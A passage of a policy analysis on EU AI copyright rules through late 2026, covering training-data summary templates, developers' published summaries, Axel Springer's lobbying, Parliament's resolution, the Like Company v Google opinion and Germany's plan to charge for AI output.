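On 30 July 2025 the EPC joined a coalition of rightsholders in rejecting the code, the template and the Commission's guidelines on the new rules. In the EPC's *Joint statement by a broad coalition of rightsholders* (2025), the coalition denied that the template would deliver sufficient transparency and called the claim that it would "a betrayal of the EU AI Act’s objectives". It also said that the Commission had largely ignored its feedback. In the longer version, News Media Europe's *Joint statement by a broad coalition of rightsholders* (2025), the coalition asked the Commission to revisit the package and called on Parliament and the member states to challenge it. The EPC had urged the member states to approve the Act eighteen months earlier.

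The final code gave rightsholders firmer promises on opt-outs and piracy sites than the third draft had, so the complaint that feedback was ignored is too sweeping there. The complaint is more convincing for the template.

### What a publisher learns about one article

Suppose a newspaper blocks a developer's crawler through robots.txt on 1 March 2025. On 10 April the crawler copies an article from its site anyway, and the developer trains a model on the article, along with pages from a million domains.

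EMMA and ENPA had wanted clarity about all sources in December 2023, but hadn't said in how much detail developers should list them. A French advisory group's *Report Task Force on the implementation of the European regulation* (Bensamoun, Ferreira and Pascal, 2024) proposed that developers disclose the web address of everything they collect online and the date of collection. The newspaper would then find its article listed with the date 10 April, 40 days after the opt-out. It still couldn't be certain that the article had survived the developer's filtering, but it would have good evidence of unlawful copying, and the developer would have to explain itself.

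Under the template, the developer lists the top 10% of domains, or 100,000. If the newspaper's website ranks 40,000th, its domain is on the list. The newspaper learns that the developer trained on something from its website, which crawler the developer used, and the months when collection began and ended. It does not learn which articles the developer took, or whether they were taken before or after 1 March. The developer could reply that it had copied everything in 2024, before the newspaper opted out.

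A website ranked 150,000th isn't on the list. The Commission recommends that developers tell rightsholders on request whether they used content from an unlisted domain, but developers are free to refuse. A small company's list stops at 1,000 domains, so it also omits the website ranked 40,000th. If the developer got the article from Common Crawl, the domain list doesn't cover it, because public datasets belong in a different field that requires only the dataset's name and a link.

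A large news site such as *Bild* would probably make the top 10%, while a small local paper might not. So the template is better for Axel Springer than for many of the smaller publishers in its associations, but it omits the date that any of them would need to enforce an opt-out.

### The case against fuller disclosure

The Commission argues that a list of individual works would no longer be a "summary", and that the Act protects trade secrets. The Commission asks for more detail about public datasets, which anyone can inspect, and less about licensed data, because the rightsholders already know about their own contracts. Developers also keep the exact mix of their data secret. The Commission adds in its *General FAQ* that the template limits the administrative burden to what is necessary for the summary's purpose.

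The argument from the word "summary" is fairly strong legally, since the recitals call for breadth rather than technical detail. Trade secrecy is a weaker reason to withhold web addresses. Bensamoun and colleagues compare training data to the ingredients of a dish, which developers can publish while keeping secret the recipe, meaning their methods of filtering and processing. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) goes further, suggesting that the big developers all train on more or less the same public web, so their domain lists would be nearly identical and reveal nothing of value. That is plausible, but outsiders can't check it until developers publish the lists.

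*How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) points out that small open-source teams have managed to fill in the template, so rich companies can too. This answers complaints about the burden of the template, but not about the burden of an item-by-item list. Buick, a legal scholar who otherwise finds the arguments against transparency unconvincing, warns in *Copyright and AI training data* (2025) that titles and authors are often missing or wrong in scraped data, and that correcting them could drive out smaller developers. A list of dated web addresses would avoid most of this work, because a crawler already needs the address to fetch a page.

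*The European Union is still caught in an AI copyright bind* (2025), from the Brussels economic think tank Bruegel, questions the purpose of disclosure. The rules are based on the assumption that transparency will lead to licences, but negotiating with millions of website owners would be expensive, and for small publishers the cost may exceed the fee. On this view, it makes sense to leave small domains off the list. Bruegel would rather widen the text-and-data-mining exception so that models can learn from everything that is lawfully accessible.

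Bruegel's point about transaction costs is a good argument against expecting a licence for every website, but it does not apply well to a company like Axel Springer, which can negotiate one contract for several large news brands. It also leaves out publishers who do not want to sell and only want to know whether developers respected their opt-out.

Buick's main objection, which is harder for publishers to answer, is that transparency only helps them enforce the rights they already have, and he considers the opt-out a weak right. If the newspaper in the example had not opted out before 10 April, it would probably learn from even a perfect list only that the developer had used its article lawfully and for free. Buick concludes that transparency is necessary but not sufficient, which helps explain why rightsholders later demanded changes to copyright law.

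### What developers have published

Most major developers signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. OpenAI, Google and Mistral signed, but Open Future found that the technical documentation for the new models they released in the second half of 2025 described the training data only briefly, in far less detail than the template requires.

For *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026), Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz searched for training-data summaries in January of that year and found four, plus a similar document from Microsoft. None came from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI. The best was from the Swiss AI Initiative, a public research project.

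The large developers published their summaries around the time fines became possible. Google's summary for Gemini 3 Pro is dated 2 July 2026, and OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July, three days before enforcement began. By 7 August researchers at Trinity College Dublin had found 39 summaries, but no developer had named the specific websites it crawled, according to AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026).

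OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra*, dated September 2026, gives the newspaper in the example even less than the limited information the template is supposed to provide. The field for the main domains lists kinds of website, such as technical repositories, government resources and "region-specific portals", but no domain names. It does not mention news sites. The collection period, from about March 2013 to May 2026, is too long to help date a copy. The only large public dataset named is Common Crawl, and the summary does not say which version. Asked whether it had bought licences for datasets, OpenAI ticked a box it had added, "Other", instead of "yes" or "no", and referred to "broad partnerships".

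By early December 2026, the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin had found 80 training-data summaries and thought another 46 were missing, according to its *GPAI Training Transparency*. The lab gave the GPT-6 Astra summary a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and Anthropic's and Meta's summaries scored about the same. Meta had stayed out of the code of practice but still had to publish summaries.

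### Enforcement in late 2026

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and request corrective measures, as Martino Lena explains in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’* (2026). Fines for breaking either copyright duty can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August and has launched a complaint tool, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

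Copyright does not seem to be the AI Office's most urgent concern. The AI Accountability Lab cites a Euractiv report that the office is looking into the summaries, but the enforcement news in the late-November *EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) is about safety incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. No company appears to have been fined over a copyright policy or a training-data summary so far. A missing domain list would be an easy first case, since the office could establish the breach just by reading the summary.

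The EU has postponed some of the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, but not these two duties. Developers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have always had a later deadline of 2 August 2027 to publish summaries. They may also leave gaps in the summaries if the information no longer exists or would be disproportionately hard to retrieve. These older models include those trained before most publishers knew they needed to opt out.

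## Axel Springer's own demands and the campaign for new copyright law, 2023 to 2026

In December 2023, days after negotiators agreed on the AI Act, Axel Springer licensed its journalism to OpenAI. The Act did not require OpenAI to buy a licence, and its copyright duties would not apply for another twenty months.

According to *Axel Springer CEO on OpenAI deal*, OpenAI pays to train its models on Axel Springer's content, and ChatGPT users also get summaries of news from Politico, Business Insider, *Bild* and *Welt*. OpenAI had a better legal reason to pay for the summaries than for training, because the text-and-data-mining exception may cover training but not showing protected text to readers. A summary that repeats only the facts of a story might not infringe any rights, though. The article doesn't give the price or its division between the two uses, so the deal is weak evidence that AI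 companies will pay for training alone.

### What the company asked for

Döpfner explained the thinking behind the OpenAI deal at a news industry congress in London on 24 April 2024. He said generative AI had at first undone about two decades of the company's work on copyright, but the talks took only two months and were "very encouraging". In a reporter's paraphrase, he also argued that publishers share an interest in a legal framework that protects their intellectual property, and that this principle outweighs short-term money. He left open whether the framework should be new copyright law or some other instrument.

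Döpfner also welcomed the opposite approach of *The New York Times*, which was suing OpenAI for training on millions of its articles. His support makes some sense, because a lawsuit by one publisher makes a licence from another look cheaper.

Two months later Axel Springer put a demand in writing in the Bundestag's lobbying register, under the title *Weiterentwicklung der gegenwärtigen Rechtslage zu einem KI-festen Urheberrecht* (2024), roughly "developing the current law into AI-proof copyright". In two sentences, the company argues that commercial training of generative models without giving rightsholders a share of the value created violates the basic idea of copyright, and that lawmakers need to clarify copyright law. It kept the same wording when it updated the entry in June 2026.

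This is the clearest demand on AI and copyright that the company has made in its own name, and it is vague. The company asks for a share of the value but does not mention consent, opt-outs or disclosure, which its associations had been arguing about for a year. Lawmakers could meet the demand by requiring licences or by imposing a levy that Axel Springer might well dislike.

The entry names the German Copyright Act, not the AI Act, as the law concerned. But Germany has limited room to act alone, since the 2019 directive obliges every member state to provide the text-and-data-mining exception. If training falls under that exception, the Bundestag cannot simply abolish the exception for AI companies. Lobbying in Berlin can also be a way to influence EU law, because the German government votes on it in the Council. The entry does not show whether Axel Springer lobbied for that purpose.

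### Whether the licence undercuts the lobbying

Axel Springer sells licences while complaining that the law is inadequate, which lets its opponents argue that the law need not change because large publishers are already getting paid. OpenAI made this argument to the EPC in June 2025, pointing to its deals with publishers.

One answer is that the law affects the price of a licence. Suppose a court would make a developer pay €10 million for training on a publisher's articles despite a valid opt-out. If the developer thinks the publisher has a one-in-ten chance of proving the copying, its expected loss is €1 million, and it would pay no more than that for a licence bought only to avoid a lawsuit. If a disclosure rule raised the chance of proof to one in two, the developer would pay up to €5 million for the same licence. Publishers with articles to license therefore gain from stronger rules even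 if they never go to court.

The licence may also help the lobbying, because it is evidence of a market that unlicensed copying could damage. For a company of Axel Springer's size, licensing and lobbying mostly support each other. The conflict is more likely to arise inside its associations, where many members have no deal and little prospect of one.

### The authors' objection

Authors have a different complaint, which is that generative AI replaces them. Initiative Urheberrecht cited Axel Springer's layoffs in September 2023 as evidence. Layoffs alone don't prove this, since publishers also cut jobs when print sales or advertising fall.

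The objection is harder to answer when it concerns who gets the money. Axel Springer wants a share for "rightsholders", which in the press usually includes the publisher, and its register entry does not cover how publishers would divide the money with journalists. The company also has an interest in using AI. In London, Döpfner said that AI could improve many journalistic processes, from detecting errors to aggregating content.

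In February 2026 Initiative Urheberrecht asked German lawmakers to require developers to get permission before training on or otherwise processing protected works. It also wanted payment for AI output, a legal presumption that would make infringement easier to prove, and a right for associations to sue. Both sides want developers to pay, but the authors also want a veto. Whether a veto would help an individual journalist depends partly on contracts, because a journalist who has already transferred the relevant rights to a publisher may no longer be able to refuse permission.

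### The Voss draft

The European Parliament took up the question in a report by the German MEP Axel Voss. His June 2025 draft, *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (Voss, 2025), lists those who gave him input. The list includes Axel Springer under its own name, along with the EPC, MVFP and EMMA-ENPA, but not BDZV.

The list is the clearest public sign that the company itself lobbied at EU level on AI and copyright, but it doesn't show what Axel Springer told Voss or whether he took any notice. The list has nearly 200 entries, some repeated, and includes Google, Meta, Microsoft, Anthropic, the toy industry and an association of German leasing companies.

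Voss agreed with rightsholders that the text-and-data-mining exception was not written for AI training, and he considered training outside its scope. But he proposed creating a new exception for training, or widening the old one, with a right to opt out. This would have left publishers with roughly the same opt-out system they already had.

They would have gained much more from Voss's proposals on payment. He wanted the Commission to make providers of general-purpose AI models start paying immediately and continue until the wider reforms were in place. His explanatory statement suggested a flat rate of perhaps 5–7% of worldwide turnover. At that rate, a developer with a turnover of €10 billion would owe €500 million to €700 million a year.

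Voss also doubted that licensing would ever benefit everyone. He argued that developers do not need every newspaper, so publishers without bargaining power may get nothing if they ask for payment. He thought only flat-rate levies or stronger collective bargaining might solve this, but wondered whether everyone involved would want either. Publishers that can already negotiate their own contracts have the least reason to support these changes.

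### What Parliament adopted

Parliament adopted its resolution on 10 March 2026 by 460 votes to 71, with 88 abstentions. It does not change the law, because only the Commission can propose EU copyright legislation. The final text, the European Parliament's *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026), differs from the draft on most of the points that matter to newspapers.

| Issue | Draft, June 2025 | Resolution, March 2026 |
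|---|---|---|
| Training and the 2019 exception | Not covered, so create a new exception or widen the old one | Application ambiguous, so clarify it quickly and add rules on licensing |
| Payment | Immediate duty on providers to pay | Commission to examine payment for past uses; no flat-rate global licence |
| Failure to disclose | Irrebuttable presumption that the developer trained on protected works | Rebuttable presumption, extended to retrieval-augmented generation |
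| Press articles in chatbot answers | Disclosure, but no separate consent rule | Express consent; Commission to explore extending the press publishers' right |
| Traffic lost to AI services | No specific remedy | Commission to assess compensation for press and news media |

The presumption addresses the problem of proof that the training-data summary left unsolved. Under Parliament's proposal, if a developer had not met its disclosure duties, the court would assume that it had used the publisher's articles, and the developer would have to prove otherwise from its own records. The draft's irrebuttable presumption would have applied even to a developer that could prove it had never used the articles, so Parliament's change seems sensible. Even if the court presumed use, that use might be lawful if the publisher had not opted out.

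Parliament also wanted developers to disclose an itemised list of the protected works they use, which rightsholders had been demanding since 2023. It qualified this with a reference to trade secrets, but stated that information about which third-party content a company used is not in itself a trade secret. It also asked the Commission to assess whether central opt-out tools are necessary and feasible, and suggested the EU's intellectual property office as an intermediary. Euronews' *EU Parliament urges new rules to protect creative works from AI training* (2026) described the report in stronger terms, as calling for a European register of every copyrighted work used in training and whether the artist had opted out.

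Parliament singled out press publishers, journalists and news editors, saying they must have "full control" over the use of their content for training. It also stated that a new licence should not count as redress for earlier unauthorised use. On that view, Axel Springer's deal with OpenAI would not by itself settle any claim over articles copied before December 2023, though the contract's terms might.

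Its rejection of a flat-rate global licence suits publishers that want to set their own price. It proposed voluntary collective licensing for smaller publishers, which would give them some of the joint bargaining power that the EPC and others had called for in 2023.

The European Magazine Media Association (EMMA), ENPA and News Media Europe welcomed the vote and, in a joint statement, asked the Commission to turn the main demands into concrete proposals quickly. Axel Springer and BDZV appear to have made no public comment on the vote.

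The technology industry had already argued that new law was unnecessary. Twelve days before the vote, the German internet industry association eco told a working group of the federal and state governments that existing EU copyright law is a balanced basis for enforcing and exploiting authors' and publishers' rights (*Stellungnahme zum Fragenkatalog der Bund-Länder-Arbeitsgruppe „KI und Urheberrecht“*, 2026). The argument is partly persuasive, since a publisher that objects can opt out and then sell a licence. But the balance depends on opt-outs working in practice, and Parliament called the current systems "often impractical".

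### Like Company v Google

The EU's Court of Justice is considering its first case on generative AI, referred by a regional court in Budapest. The publisher Like Company sued Google because Google's Gemini chatbot used news articles to answer users' questions. Advocate General Szpunar gave the judges a non-binding opinion on 3 November 2026.

Szpunar (2026), in *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*, treated the training of the model separately from its later use of articles in answers. He considered the questions about training hypothetical and therefore inadmissible, because nothing supported the assumption that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles. He discussed them anyway but warned that some of his views were provisional.

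Those views mostly go against publishers. Szpunar accepted that training involves copying protected works. But he appears to read the text-and-data-mining exception as covering it, since he found that the three-step test for copyright exceptions gives no reason for a different interpretation. He also concluded that training is not an "online use" of a press publication, which is what the press publishers' right covers. A publisher would then have to rely on the copyright in individual articles, which initially belongs to the journalists who wrote them. If the Court agrees, lawmakers would have to change the law to give Axel Springer the clarification it wants.

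Szpunar was more favourable to publishers on retrieval-augmented generation, where the chatbot fetches articles to answer a question. He treated this as an online use of a press publication and presumed that Gemini had used Like Company's articles this way. In his view, the use was not "manifestly free" under the press publishers' right, which exempts some uses, such as very short extracts.

That does not mean Google needs a licence for every answer about the news. Szpunar thought some technical copies made during retrieval matter legally while others are freely permitted, depending on the circumstances. The case also raises the questions of whether an answer reproduces the article or makes it available to the public, whether Google is the one doing so, and whether publishers implicitly consent. But the distinction favours the part of Axel Springer's business that depends on current news.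 The company's licence with OpenAI covers both summaries and training, and publishers' legal position now looks stronger on summaries than on training.

The Court had already strengthened the press publishers' right in May 2026. According to Advertising Information Group's *AIG Newsletter 25 May 2026* (2026), it ruled that member states may give press publishers a right to fair payment when platforms use their content. Publishers must remain free to refuse permission or waive the payment, and member states cannot make a platform pay if it doesn't use the publishers' publications.

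### The copyright review

The Commission began reviewing the 2019 Copyright Directive in the same month. It collected evidence from 13 May to 25 June 2026, and the Advertising Information Group expected a possible legislative proposal in early 2027.

In May 2025 the culture ministries of 15 governments called for better copyright protection, citing shortcomings in the draft code of practice. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *Call to safeguard copyright in AI development backed by most EU countries* that Spain wanted to revise the copyright directive. Bertuzzi also expected a clash with economy ministries. On 12 May 2026, eight states including Germany and Spain put the directive on the culture ministers' agenda, according to Agence Europe's *Eight EU countries in favour of fair remuneration for AI*.

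On 17 November 2026, Euronews' *Time for action* (2026) reported the next appeal, in which Germany and ten other states specifically urged the Commission to propose a law. By 20 November, Germany had 14 supporters, including France, Poland and Spain, according to Hesse's report from the ministers' meeting in Brussels, *KI und Urheberrecht* (2026).

A qualified majority in the Council requires 55% of member states, representing 65% of the EU's population. Fifteen of the 27 states is just enough to meet the first condition. But the initiative came from culture ministers, led by Germany's Wolfram Weimer, and each country's vote is decided by its government as a whole. In 2023 the German, French and Italian governments resisted binding rules for AI models while their creative industries demanded them.

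### Germany's plan to charge for output

A week later the news agency dpa reported on the German government's response to the Commission's consultation. The government had not published the response by 28 November, according to *Bundesregierung will Vergütung für KI-Output* (Cornelißen, 2026). The government wants providers of generative AI to pay when their systems generate content that competes with human work, whatever they trained the systems on.

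Justice minister Stefanie Hubig had outlined the reasoning on 9 November. Rightsholders can usually prove that a developer trained on their work only if it is recognisable in the output. Even then, EU law may not apply. Hubig cited GEMA's case against the music generator Suno, in which a Munich court had applied US law to training in the United States. A payment for output avoids both problems, because the rightsholder doesn't have to trace a particular work and EU law covers content generated in the EU.

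Collecting societies would distribute the money, but only to rightsholders who let developers train on their works for free. Those who opt out would continue to negotiate licences individually. A small local newspaper that AI companies are unlikely to approach would probably take the payment. Axel Springer would have more reason to opt out and negotiate, unless the payments exceeded its licence fees.

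The plan therefore offers something to the publishers Voss worried about, while still letting large publishers license their work. But for publishers that accept the payment, it comes close to the flat-rate licence that Parliament opposed.

The government's aim closely matches Axel Springer's register entry. Schwarzkopp (2026) reports in *Bundesregierung will Suno & Co für generierte Musik zur Kasse bitten* that the government wants rightsholders to receive "a fair share of the value creation". Axel Springer had asked for a share of the value two years earlier, but the similarity is poor evidence of influence because rightsholders use the phrase all the time. The collecting societies are a likelier source for the payment mechanism. Cornelißen notes that a board member of VG Wort, which collects for authors and publishers, outlined a similar payment in November 2025, speaking in a personal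 capacity, and that GEMA told a Bundestag committee in February 2026 that payment should also cover output. Both societies would earn administration fees from the mechanism.

The government also wants providers to prove that they comply with EU copyright law regardless of where they trained their models, which revives an idea that negotiators dropped from the AI Act in 2023. It is more cautious than Parliament on the press. It acknowledges that publishers lose readers, and with them advertising and subscription income, when AI systems summarise current articles. But it only asks the EU to examine whether copyright law has gaps in this area and whether publishers can enforce their right.

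The government itself warned that new rules could make AI models more expensive or less available in Europe. It is also unclear what counts as competing content. An advertising text probably does, but computer code might not. A justice ministry spokesman left open how the government would collect from Chinese providers, according to Unternehmen-Heute's *Urheberrecht*.

Neither Axel Springer nor BDZV appears to have responded publicly to the plan by early December 2026. In its work programme, the Commission has scheduled a legislative package, which includes copyright, for the second quarter of 2027. Parliament and the Council would then have to negotiate it.
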